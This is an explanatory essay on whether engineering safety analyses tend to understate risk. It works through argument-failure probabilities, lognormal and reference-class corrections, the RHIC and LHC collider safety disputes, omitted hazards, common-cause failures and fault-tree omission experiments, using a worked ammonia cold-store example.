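# Do errors in safety analyses systematically understate risk?

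## Safety analyses, their errors and how to tell their direction

A safety analysis is a structured argument or calculation about how likely a system is to cause serious harm. Engineers write them for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and railways, and AI developers now publish them for their own models. A regulator or manager uses the result to decide whether the system may run, often by comparing an estimated accident rate with a limit. The estimate can be only slightly below the limit. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) gives the example of an aircraft system that is allowed at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours, for which analysts estimate a rate of 0.8 per million. If the true rate is more than 25% above the estimate, the regulator has approved a system that exceeds the limit.

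A safety analysis can estimate a risk as lower than it really is, or higher. Some errors in each direction are unavoidable. Errors are one-sided when those in one direction are more frequent or larger than those in the other. If safety analyses tend to understate risk, readers should raise the figures before acting on them, and need some idea of how much to raise them.

### What a safety analysis contains

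A probabilistic risk assessment lists accident scenarios, gives each a probability and adds up the probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the method on power plants since the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), analysts first name the harm to prevent, then list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and work out which further failures would lead from that event to the harm.

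Imagine a cold store that keeps ammonia in a single tank beside a residential street. The analysts want to prevent a gas cloud from killing someone outside the fence, and they find three ways this could happen.

| Starting event | Frequency per year | Safeguards that must also fail | Deadly releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pipe breaks | 1 in 100 | Shut-off valve (1 in 100), then operator at the hand valve (1 in 10) | 1 in 100,000 |
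| A driver overfills the tank | 1 in 10 | Level alarm (1 in 100), then gas scrubber (1 in 50) | 1 in 50,000 |
| A lorry hits the tank | 1 in 1,000 | Steel barrier (1 in 50) | 1 in 50,000 |

Each row is one path through an event tree, and the analysts multiply the figures along the row, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A figure such as the valve's "1 in 100" comes from a fault tree, a diagram of the ways one safeguard can fail. For example, the gas sensor might miss the leak 6 times in 1,000 and the valve might stick 4 times in 1,000. The operator's 1 in 10 comes from a separate study of human error. Adding the last column gives one deadly release in 20,000 years.

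The analysts are unsure of every input, so they use a computer to repeat the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. They might then report a rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000 per year, with a central figure of 1 in 20,000. The NRC treats this spread as the proper result and holds that a single number cannot replace it.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects, ties the claim to "a given application in a given environment". The practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, all listed in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). For the cold store, the top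 claim might be that the tank is safe enough to hold twenty tonnes of ammonia on this site. That claim would rest on narrower ones, such as that the owner has found the hazards, the safeguards work and the staff maintain them. Valve test logs and training records would support these, and the figure of 1 in 20,000 may well be included as further evidence. A safety case ends in a verdict rather than a rate, so it understates the risk when it concludes that a tank is "safe enough" but the true risk is above the limit.

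### Four meanings of "analyses understate risk"

A risk estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value to compare it with. Kaplan and Garrick define that value through a thought experiment in which the same plant runs for millions of years and the accidents are counted. Nobody can do this, but the count would be a definite number, and the analyst's figure is an estimate of it. Conservatism, the deliberate choice of assumptions that make a risk look larger, complicates the comparison. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that the analysis should be independent of the decision maker's preferences, which would leave caution to the person who decides. Where analysts build caution into the estimate anyway, an overestimate is partly intentional.

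The statement that safety analyses understate risk can then mean that most estimates are too low, that the average estimate is too low, that the worst errors are understatements, or that the ranges analysts state around their estimates are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than the analysts expect. Some of these can easily be true while others are false, as the following example of five invented plants shows.

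| Plant | Estimated accidents per million years | True accidents per million years | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | Overstated 2 times |
| B | 6 | 3 | Overstated 2 times |
| C | 50 | 25 | Overstated 2 times |
| D | 8 | 4 | Overstated 2 times |
| E | 10 | 1,000 | Understated 100 times |

The analysts overstated the risk at four of the five plants, but their average error and their worst error are both understatements. Together the plants have 1,042 accidents per million years, where the analysts expected 94, and plant E accounts for nearly all of them. Suppose each analyst also gave a range from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, and expected the true rate to fall inside it 80 percent of the time. It does for four of the five plants, so the ranges are right as often as the analysts expected.

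In another example, all five plants have estimates of 10 accidents per million years, but four have true rates of 20 and the fifth has a true rate of 0.1. Most of the estimates are too low, but the largest error is an overstatement by a factor of 100. The direction of the average error depends on how it is calculated. In total, the plants have about 80 accidents per million years against a forecast of 50, so the estimates understate the risk. But the geometric mean of the ratios of estimated to true rates is about 1.4, which means the estimates overstate it. This is the usual way to compare estimates of rare events, because they differ by factors of ten. People who care about expected deaths should add up the accidents, while people who want to correct a typical estimate may prefer the geometric mean, so the two groups could disagree about the direction of the errors in the same record.

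Uncertainty ranges that are too narrow are a separate fault, and they do not show whether estimates are too high or too low. If an analyst claims accuracy within a factor of three but is wrong by a factor of thirty, upward as often as downward, readers have reason to widen the range but not to shift it. Modern assessments try to address this problem. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* adds a fourth question to the three old ones, about how confident the analysts are in their answers. According to Kaplan and Garrick, a review committee's main criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC's large 1975 assessment, concerned the uncertainty of its risk curves, which is closer to a complaint about ranges than about direction.

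### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even a well-made range covers only the doubts that the analysts put into the calculation. Rae and colleagues imagine a practitioner who reports a risk of one in a hundred million per year "if the estimated failure rates hold and the model is correct", and an audience that hears only the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that lost condition into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

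P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only term the analysis provides. P(¬A) is the chance of argument failure, meaning that the reasoning is unsound and its estimate doesn't apply. P(X|¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

Ord and colleagues consider a report that gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The first product in the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Better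 data on the scenarios in the report would hardly change the total.

Of the two added terms, the chance of argument failure is easier to estimate. Ord and colleagues split soundness into three conditions: the underlying theory is adequate, the model built from it fits the case, and the calculation is correct. Each has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists had not yet discovered radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. Ord and colleagues base a rough estimate of how often arguments fail on retractions of biomedical papers. By one estimate, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers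 would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. They regard this as a floor, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedical retractions are a loose proxy for errors in engineering reports, but they suggest that assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of argument failure is optimistic.

The formula does not specify P(X|¬A), the probability of harm if the argument fails, and the total risk can depend almost entirely on it. If the chance of failure stays at one in a thousand, a P(X|¬A) of one in ten gives a total risk of about one in 10,000, while one in a million gives about two in a billion, only double the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues met this difficulty when they applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. They supposed, for illustration, that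 society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and assumed only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety report was seriously flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, P(X|¬A) would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought it too bold to assume so without a substantive argument. A physicist who knows of no reason why unknown physics should lead to catastrophe could defend a far smaller value, and the formula cannot be used to settle the disagreement.

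Unlike a system with no predecessors, the cold store has an ordinary ammonia tank, so the record of similar tanks can still be used if the analysts' argument is unsound. Those tanks form a reference class, a set of comparable past cases that gives a starting estimate. Suppose their record shows one deadly release per 1,000 tank-years, and the argument has a one in ten chance of being unsound. The corrected rate is then about one in 7,000 years, three times the original estimate.

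This does not mean that every analysis understates risk. Ord and colleagues concede that extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as easily as raise it, unless the estimate is so small that almost any alternative is larger.

### Why the direction is hard to measure

Waiting and counting accidents barely works as a test of the safety analyses that matter most. As Rae and colleagues point out, when an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, a plant's forty years without one are negligible evidence that the assessment was correct. If the claimed rate is right, the chance of forty years without an accident is 99.996 percent. If the true rate is a thousand times higher, the chance is still 96 percent. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a person who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end up 51 percent confident in the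 lower one. Even to make a hundredfold understatement implausible (less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no accident) would take some 750 such plants, all running for forty years without an accident.

An accident in those forty years, by contrast, would favour the thousandfold higher rate by nearly a thousand to one. A single accident can therefore expose a gross understatement of risk, while an overstatement shows up only as a very long period without accidents, which nobody investigates. As a result, a collection of famous failures will make analyses seem to systematically understate risk whether or not they do. A fair test has to include the plants where nothing happened, as pooled records such as those of nuclear reactors do. Even these records are an imperfect test, because owners use assessments to find and repair weak points, so the later record comes from a safer plant than the one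 the analysts described.

Few people have attempted such tests. Rae and colleagues searched for studies of whether quantitative risk assessment does what its users claim, and found very little direct evidence either way. They traced one published claim, that fault trees underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude", to a hypothetical remark in a doctoral thesis, with no data behind it. Two years earlier, Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012), in *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment*, had concluded that logical reasoning, but not empirical evidence, supports public faith in risk estimates.

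Researchers have tested how closely safety analyses agree with one another. In several benchmark exercises, different teams received the same data about a chemical installation and used methods of their choice to estimate how likely a gas release was to kill civilians. Rae and colleagues report that the estimates commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and some by a factor of a million. When two estimates differ by a factor of a million, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. These differences are good evidence that the errors are large, but they don't show whether the errors tend to understate or overstate risk, since the lower estimate may be the correct one. Comparing the estimates with those of an expert panel would not settle this either. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, found that expert estimates of risk have no superior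 accuracy and that methods of combining them do not improve their validity.

Estimates for frequent events are easier to check than estimates for rare ones. Ord and colleagues recommend asking whether the same theory correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. At the cold store, the analysts expected an overfilled tank once in ten years, or four times in forty. If the log shows twelve, their figure for that row of the table was probably about three times too low, and the owner can find this out without anyone being hurt. The owner can't check the rest of the row this way. The analysts estimated that an overfill in which the alarm and the scrubber both fail would happen once in 50,000 years, and forty years of records are too short to test that estimate.

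## Why flawed arguments exaggerate their own conclusion

If analysts estimate one accident in a million years, they can overstate the rate by at most that much, because the true rate cannot be below zero. They can understate it by far more. This is true even if they are equally likely to err in either direction.

The estimate for the cold store is one deadly release in 20,000 years. If the analysts are wrong by a factor of ten, and are equally likely to be too high or too low, the true rate is either one in 2,000 years or one in 200,000. The average of these rates is about one in 4,000 years, five times the estimate. Residents who want to know their chance of a release next year should use that average.

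### How uncertainty raises the average

A numerical example in Taleb (2012), *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, can be applied to a flood wall. Suppose a river's highest level each year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and the wall stands 6 metres above the average peak. The river has a 1 in 32,000 chance of overtopping the wall in a given year. But the engineers only estimated the standard deviation, and it is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8 metres. With 1.2 the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million, and with 1.8 it is about 1 in 2,300. The average of these two chances is about 1 in 4,700, roughly seven times the original figure, although the average standard deviation is still 1.5 metres.

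The effect is larger for rarer events and reverses for common ones. If the wall were only 1 metre high, the same doubt would lower the estimated chance of a flood from 25.2 to 24.6 percent. Taleb also points out that the error rate is itself an estimate with its own error, and so on without end. Each further layer of doubt raises the estimated probability of extreme events. He accepts that analysts must stop somewhere, but wants them to say where.

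For failure rates, analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

Analysts usually express their uncertainty with the 95th percentile, the value they think the true rate has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. It equals the median times exp(1.645σ). If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, σ is 1.40 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. Half of that mean comes from the 8 percent of cases where the true rate is more than seven times the median.

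The multiplier depends heavily on the stated range, rising from 1.25 when the 95th percentile is three times the median to 50 when it is a hundred times the median. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide written mainly at NASA, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring warn that experts asked for a 95th percentile tend to give something closer to the 75th. If "ten times the median" is really the 75th percentile, the multiplier is about 340, and half of the mean comes from rates more than 100,000 times the median, about which nobody is likely to have evidence. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction of the correction than for its size.

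The correction does not imply that most estimates are too low. An analyst who correctly reports the median will underestimate the risk half the time. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, an analyst who reports the mean will overestimate the risk about three times in four, but will get the total number of accidents right.

The difference between the most likely failure probability and the mean can decide whether a system passes. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, studied safety integrity levels, the bands engineers use to grade safety equipment. Level 2 equipment fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. If an assessor thinks the most likely failure probability is 3 in 1,000, in the middle of the band, but is less than about 67 percent confident that the equipment meets level 2, the mean failure probability falls into the worse band,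 level 1. They also asked twelve experts to judge a nuclear safety system. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that the system met level 2, yet their mean failure probability was 1 in 100, on the boundary with level 1.

### Falling back on the reference class

The lognormal correction assumes that the analysis's central estimate is roughly right. If the argument is unsound, readers are left with their starting estimate, as in the cold store example.

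Suppose a polling model gives a challenger a one in a billion chance of beating the mayor, but there is perhaps a 1 in 100 chance that someone mixed up two columns of data. If they did, the reader is back to roughly even odds, so the challenger's overall chance is about 1 in 200. A faulty model is more likely to have understated the challenger's chances than overstated them, because the reader's starting point was far above one in a billion. A lottery with a billion tickets is different because one in a billion is already the natural starting point for any particular ticket, and a misunderstanding about the draw gives no reason to raise it. Ord and colleagues also cite lotteries as proof that people can sometimes justify very small probabilities.

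An argument with a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound can therefore lower a risk to no less than about a hundredth of its starting value, however small the number it produces. This assumes that the starting value still applies if the argument fails. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the worst case, in which a system always fails if its safety claim is false. If x is the doubt about the claim and y is the claimed failure probability, the probability of failure is then at most x + y − xy. To support a requirement of 1 in 1,000 with a claim of 1 in 10,000, an expert would need to be 99.91 percent confident in the claim. A requirement of 1 in 100,000 would need more than 99.999 percent confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubt any real expert would express. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a systematic way to calculate how much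 confidence an argument provides.

Many analyses are partly right, and a gradual version of the correction allows for this. Suppose similar plants form a reference class centred on one accident in 100,000 years, or 10^-5 per year, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. About two thirds of them then have true rates between 10^-6 and 10^-4. Suppose also that analyses of such plants have errors with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, which is plausible given how widely teams disagreed in the benchmark exercises. Bayes' theorem gives the analysis a weight of

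1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2,

and the reference class gets the other 0.8. An estimate of 10^-9 is four powers of ten below the centre of the class, so the corrected figure is 0.8 powers below it, at 10^-5.8.

| Analysts' estimate per year | Corrected estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 (1 in a billion) | 10^-5.8 (1 in 630,000) | Raised 1,600 times |
| 10^-7 (1 in 10 million) | 10^-5.4 (1 in 250,000) | Raised 40 times |
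| 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) | 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) | None |
| 10^-3 (1 in 1,000) | 10^-4.6 (1 in 40,000) | Lowered 40 times |
| 10^-2 (1 in 100) | 10^-4.4 (1 in 25,000) | Lowered 250 times |

The correction raises reassuring estimates and lowers alarming ones, which is one reason to expect some alarms to prove false. Across all the plants the errors cancel out, at least when measured in powers of ten. But suppose regulators approve only the plants with an estimate below one in a million. About a third pass. Among these, the typical estimate is about 1 in 29 million and the typical true rate is about 1 in 310,000, so the analyses understate the risk nearly a hundredfold. The true rate exceeds the limit at about 70 percent of the approved plants. The analyses of the rejected plants typically overstate the risk about ninefold, but if those plants never open, there will be no operating records to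 show it.

This is probably the most important mathematical reason to expect one-sided error in practice. No analyst in the example is biased towards finding a plant safe, but people rely on the analyses of approved plants, and most of those understate the risk.

### What the corrections assume

Both calculations treat the analysts' figure as a median. If it is already a mean, multiplying it by 2.7 counts the same uncertainty twice. Reports often leave this unclear. Britton and colleagues take a contractor's figure of 50 failures per million hours and add uncertainty, with the 95th percentile at nine times the median. If 50 is the median, the mean becomes 122. If 50 is the mean, the median falls to 20, so adding uncertainty makes the typical component look safer. They write that aerospace analysts usually treat such figures as means, often without a strong reason, and they recommend treating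 them as medians by default.

The corrected figures in the table are medians too. In the first row, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.9 powers of ten, which makes the mean about eight times the median. Expected deaths depend on the mean, so the figure to use in calculating them is 1 in 76,000 instead of 1 in 630,000.

The correction also depends on whether errors are independent. If four teams make independent errors and all arrive at 10^-9, their combined error has a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the corrected estimate is 10^-7. If the four teams share one flawed model, they provide no more evidence than a single team, and the corrected estimate stays at 10^-5.8, sixteen times higher. Analysts may also have already used the reference class, for example by taking failure rates from similar plants. If they have made the full correction and reported 10^-5.8,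 a reader who corrects it again will get 10^-5.2 and discard most of what the analysts learned about this particular plant.

The choice of reference class matters most when the analysis is unreliable. If the class were centred on 10^-7 instead of 10^-5, the estimate of 10^-9 would become 10^-7.4. With a class centred on 10^-3, it would become 10^-4.2, which is 1,600 times higher than 10^-7.4. Defending the corrected number therefore requires defending the choice of class. A new technology may have no suitable class, in which case we can conclude from the mathematics only that a tiny estimate is probably too low.

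### Errors on both sides of the collider dispute

Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. The first major dispute concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Critics feared that it could create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Two groups of physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. One group, led by Arnon Dar, put the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten years below 1 in 50 million. The other, led by Wit Busza, derived several limits from the Moon's survival, the weakest of which was about 1 in 10,000.

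Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, showed that both groups had misread their own limits. Busza's group wrote that even the limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar's group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but a risk equal to their limit would make the Earth's destruction likely within that time. Kent later suggested how Busza's group might have gone wrong. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would be expected to have made only one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000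 risk.

Busza's group removed the reassuring phrases after Kent's criticism, though in 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) stresses that these mistakes do not show that RHIC was dangerous. The groups had calculated upper limits on the risk, and Kent notes that the true risk may be exactly zero. Busza's group also considered the theoretical case against strangelets sufficient by itself. Kent's article mistakenly doubled the weakest limit from Busza's group, which made the risk look greater, and Kent corrected the error in 2015.

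The cosmic-ray argument also overlooked that people can only live on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. According to Ord and colleagues, RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's relatively late formation to derive a new limit of one in a trillion per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* then alleged a "fundamental error" in their argument. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the paper by Dar's group. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that the argument is unsound, far above the risk the paper was meant to bound.

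The later dispute over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was about microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Even a one in a billion chance that the underlying physics is wrong is vastly larger. Mangano's published safety study, written with Steven Giddings, gave no such number. Ord and colleagues praise it for using three arguments, each of which applies if the previous ones fail: black holes should evaporate, any that don't should keep their electric charge, and any dangerous ones that neither evaporate nor keep their charge would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. This is a much better defence than one long calculation, provided the three arguments don't share an error. Kent had warned about shared errors in the RHIC case, where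 the limits drawn from astronomy relied partly on the same theory as the other arguments.

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) proposed a case the study had missed. A black hole might evaporate so slowly at first that it could grow inside the Earth, and then release as much energy each second as a large nuclear bomb. The same object inside a dense star would be too faint to notice, so the survival of such stars would not rule out the danger. In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied that a black hole of that size would emit about a tenth of a microwatt, and that Plaga had overstated the power by a factor of 10^23. They traced the error to Plaga's use of a formula relating mass to size where it does not hold.

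Plaga answered that Giddings and Mangano had used the standard theory of black hole radiation, whereas the warning rested on a different published model. But Plaga did not explain why radiation that was supposed to be weaker than the standard theory predicts would be 10^23 times stronger for a black hole of that size, so Giddings and Mangano's objection seems better supported on this point. However, *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that they left some of Plaga's arguments unanswered, including the claim that very light black holes might pass through the stars used in the safety study.

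If Plaga's argument is unsound, readers should return to their earlier view of the LHC, just as they should if a safety report is unsound.

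## Missing hazards, missing safeguards and failures that are not independent

A probabilistic risk assessment adds up the frequencies of the accident scenarios its analysts thought of, so the total can be wrong even if every number in it is right. Because no frequency can be negative, leaving out a scenario can lower the total but never raise it.

The three paths that the analysts found for the cold store add up to one deadly release in 20,000 years. If they had not thought of the lorry, they would have reported one in 33,000. Suppose they overlooked a fourth path, in which a contractor drains oil from the tank and leaves the valve open, and that this causes a deadly release once in 5,000 years. The true rate is then one in 4,000 years, five times the estimate. Better data on pipes, alarms and barriers would not reveal the error. Analysts can also overstate the total by counting one accident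 under two headings, but a reviewer can spot a duplicate by reading the list, and can't spot a missing entry that way.

The relative error grows as a plant improves. Suppose the listed paths together cause one deadly release in 20,000 years, and so do the unlisted ones, so that the estimate is half the true rate. The owner then makes releases through the listed paths ten times rarer. The estimate falls to one in 200,000 years, but the true rate falls only to about one in 18,000, so the estimate is now one-eleventh of the true rate.

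A similar omission affected the Castle Bravo test, one of Ord and colleagues' examples, in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when hit by neutrons. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert. But the fastest neutrons in the explosion broke up lithium-7 too, and this also produced tritium. The yield was about two and a half times the predicted 6 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had given a range for the yield, but it did not allow for this error, presumably because it reflected only their doubts about the reactions they had included. They knew that the bomb contained lithium-7 but assumed that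 it would do nothing, so an omission can involve something the analysts already know about.

### How often accidents follow paths that analysts left out

A less famous explosion came from a hazard that an ordinary industrial analysis had missed. Miller (2022), in *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, describes a plant where Miller was the lead safety engineer. It held huge quantities of flammable gas and liquid and had run for 30 years without a serious fire. The building that exploded was a water treatment unit in one corner of the site, outside the area that the risk model marked as dangerous. A separator had failed and let liquid hydrocarbons into the water system, and gas collected in the building until a heater ignited it. Nobody died. Miller calls the hazard entirely predictable and blames the model for drawing attention to the places with the most equipment. In another case, engineers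 put so much effort into preventing fires that none of them considered the narcotic effect of hydrocarbon gas, which killed two men in an enclosed space.

Such stories don't show what share of serious accidents follow paths missing from the analysis, but Miller comes close to giving a figure. Risk models for process plants usually count the flanges, pumps, pipes and other equipment and give each type a leak frequency. Yet almost half of major leaks don't involve the failure of any such component, according to Miller (2018) in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*. In the later paper, Miller reviewed thirteen well-known accidents in the process industries and found only one that was specific to a type of equipment. In that accident, at Mumbai High, a ship struck a riser, the pipe that carries oil or gas up to a platform. At Bhopal and Texas City, no equipment had failed.

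A model's total can include leaks whose causes the model leaves out, because the databases assign each leak to some piece of equipment, whatever caused it. On the Piper Alpha platform, workers had removed a relief valve for maintenance and left a loosely fitted cover over the opening. A database would list the accident under flanges, although the flange had not failed, and this would raise the recorded leak rate for all flanges. The total for an average plant could therefore be about right even if the model has no entry for careless maintenance, but it would be too low for a badly run plant and too high for a well-run one. The "almost half" figure is good evidence that analysts leave out causes, and weaker evidence that they understate totals. Miller is also a committed critic who refused to carry out such assessments for the last 20 years of a career in safety engineering.

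### Missing safeguards

Leaving out a safeguard, by contrast, overstates the risk. If the cold store's analysts had forgotten that an operator can close the hand valve after a pipe breaks, the first row of their table would have shown one deadly release in 10,000 years instead of one in 100,000. The total would have been about one in 7,000 years, nearly three times too high.

Miller reports that some companies have built installations with welded joints instead of flanges because each flange adds to the calculated risk. But flanges let workers isolate a section of pipe, inspect it and maintain the safety equipment, and the models leave out this benefit. The models therefore overstate the danger of a plant with flanges, and an owner who trusts them may remove flanges that were making the plant safer.

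Missing hazards are probably more common than missing safeguards. Designing and installing a safeguard produces drawings and test logs that analysts can check, and the owner has good reason to point it out. No such records exist for the ways a plant might fail. The main undocumented safeguard is improvised recovery. Analysts can't list in advance everything a resourceful operator might try, and cautious analysts may give no credit for it even when they can. But the resulting error is usually limited. If an improvised action works half the time, ignoring it only doubles the estimated risk from that path, whereas the risk from a missing hazard can exceed the total from the listed hazards by any factor. This argument is based on how analysts work, and confirming it would require counting both kinds of omission in real analyses.

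A safeguard can also create a hazard. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of dams and levees, which make people feel safe enough to build on a flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is larger than before. An analyst who counts only the drop in flood frequency will miss the damage to the added buildings.

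### Common-cause failure

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of a reactor's emergency core cooling systems. As Slovic and colleagues explain, the designers had meant the systems to be independent, but their electrical control cables ran too close together. The operators kept the core cool with other pumps, a kind of recovery that an analysis can easily leave out.

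A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards which analysts had assumed to fail independently. Suppose two barriers each fail once in a thousand demands, meaning occasions when they are needed. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. Now let q be the chance that a barrier fails and β the share of its failures that have a cause common to both barriers. The chance that both fail is then about

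βq + (1 − β)²q².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. If β is 5 percent, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The total is about fifty times the figure for independent barriers, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures. Adding more barriers barely reduces the total if the shared cause disables them all.

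| Number of barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

An analyst who multiplies the figures for three barriers understates the risk by a factor of about 50,000. Very small estimates are the most prone to this error because they often come from multiplying many such figures.

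If two barriers each fail once in a thousand demands, and just one in a thousand of those failures is shared, the risk of both failing together is about double what it would be if they were independent. Engineers would need about a million tests to observe a thousand failures of one such barrier, so they can rarely show from test records alone that two barriers are independent enough. They have to argue from the design, for example by showing that the barriers use different power supplies and different kinds of sensor. Miller lists shared causes that a design review could easily miss, including a plant's permit system, its maintenance budget and a single incompetent technician who works on several systems.

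Ignoring shared causes can also overstate a risk, but only slightly. For the cold store's shut-off valve, the analysts added 6 sensor failures and 4 sticking valves to get 10 failures in 1,000. If the valve stuck only when the sensor had also failed, the true figure would be 6. With two components, this kind of error is at most a factor of two. Safeguards can also be less likely to fail together than if they were independent. For example, an operator who knows that an alarm is broken may watch the tank more closely. But shared power, weather, staff and budgets mostly make safeguards more likely to fail together, so assuming independence is one of the clearest sources of one-sided error.

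Engineers have known about common-cause failure for decades, and fault-tree methods can include it. If 10 percent of failures are shared, an analyst who assumes 5 percent understates the risk by a factor of two, but one who assumes complete independence understates it by a factor of about 100.

### Why people overlook the gaps

Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment, first published in 1978, that tested whether reviewers would notice when a list of hazards is badly incomplete. It used a familiar problem, a car that will not start. The researchers gave college students a fault tree with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

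Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions told every group that the branches shown probably did not cover all possibilities. Students who noticed the missing branches should have moved their share to "all other problems". Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience also took part. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without starting, ignition and mischief.

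| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16 percent of the missing share to "other" in the first case and 28 percent in the second. They spread the rest over the branches they could see; the battery's share, for instance, rose from 26 to 43 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same tree moved 16 percent. Still, the mechanics failed to move more than half of it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*,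 people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, though they too failed to adjust fully.

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate three explanations. The original explanation was availability. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a cause left off the tree does not come to mind. The second, raised by Hirt and Castellan in 1988, is ambiguity. A worn spark plug belongs under "ignition", but if that branch is missing, people may reasonably count it under "engine". The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, so "other" should be small.

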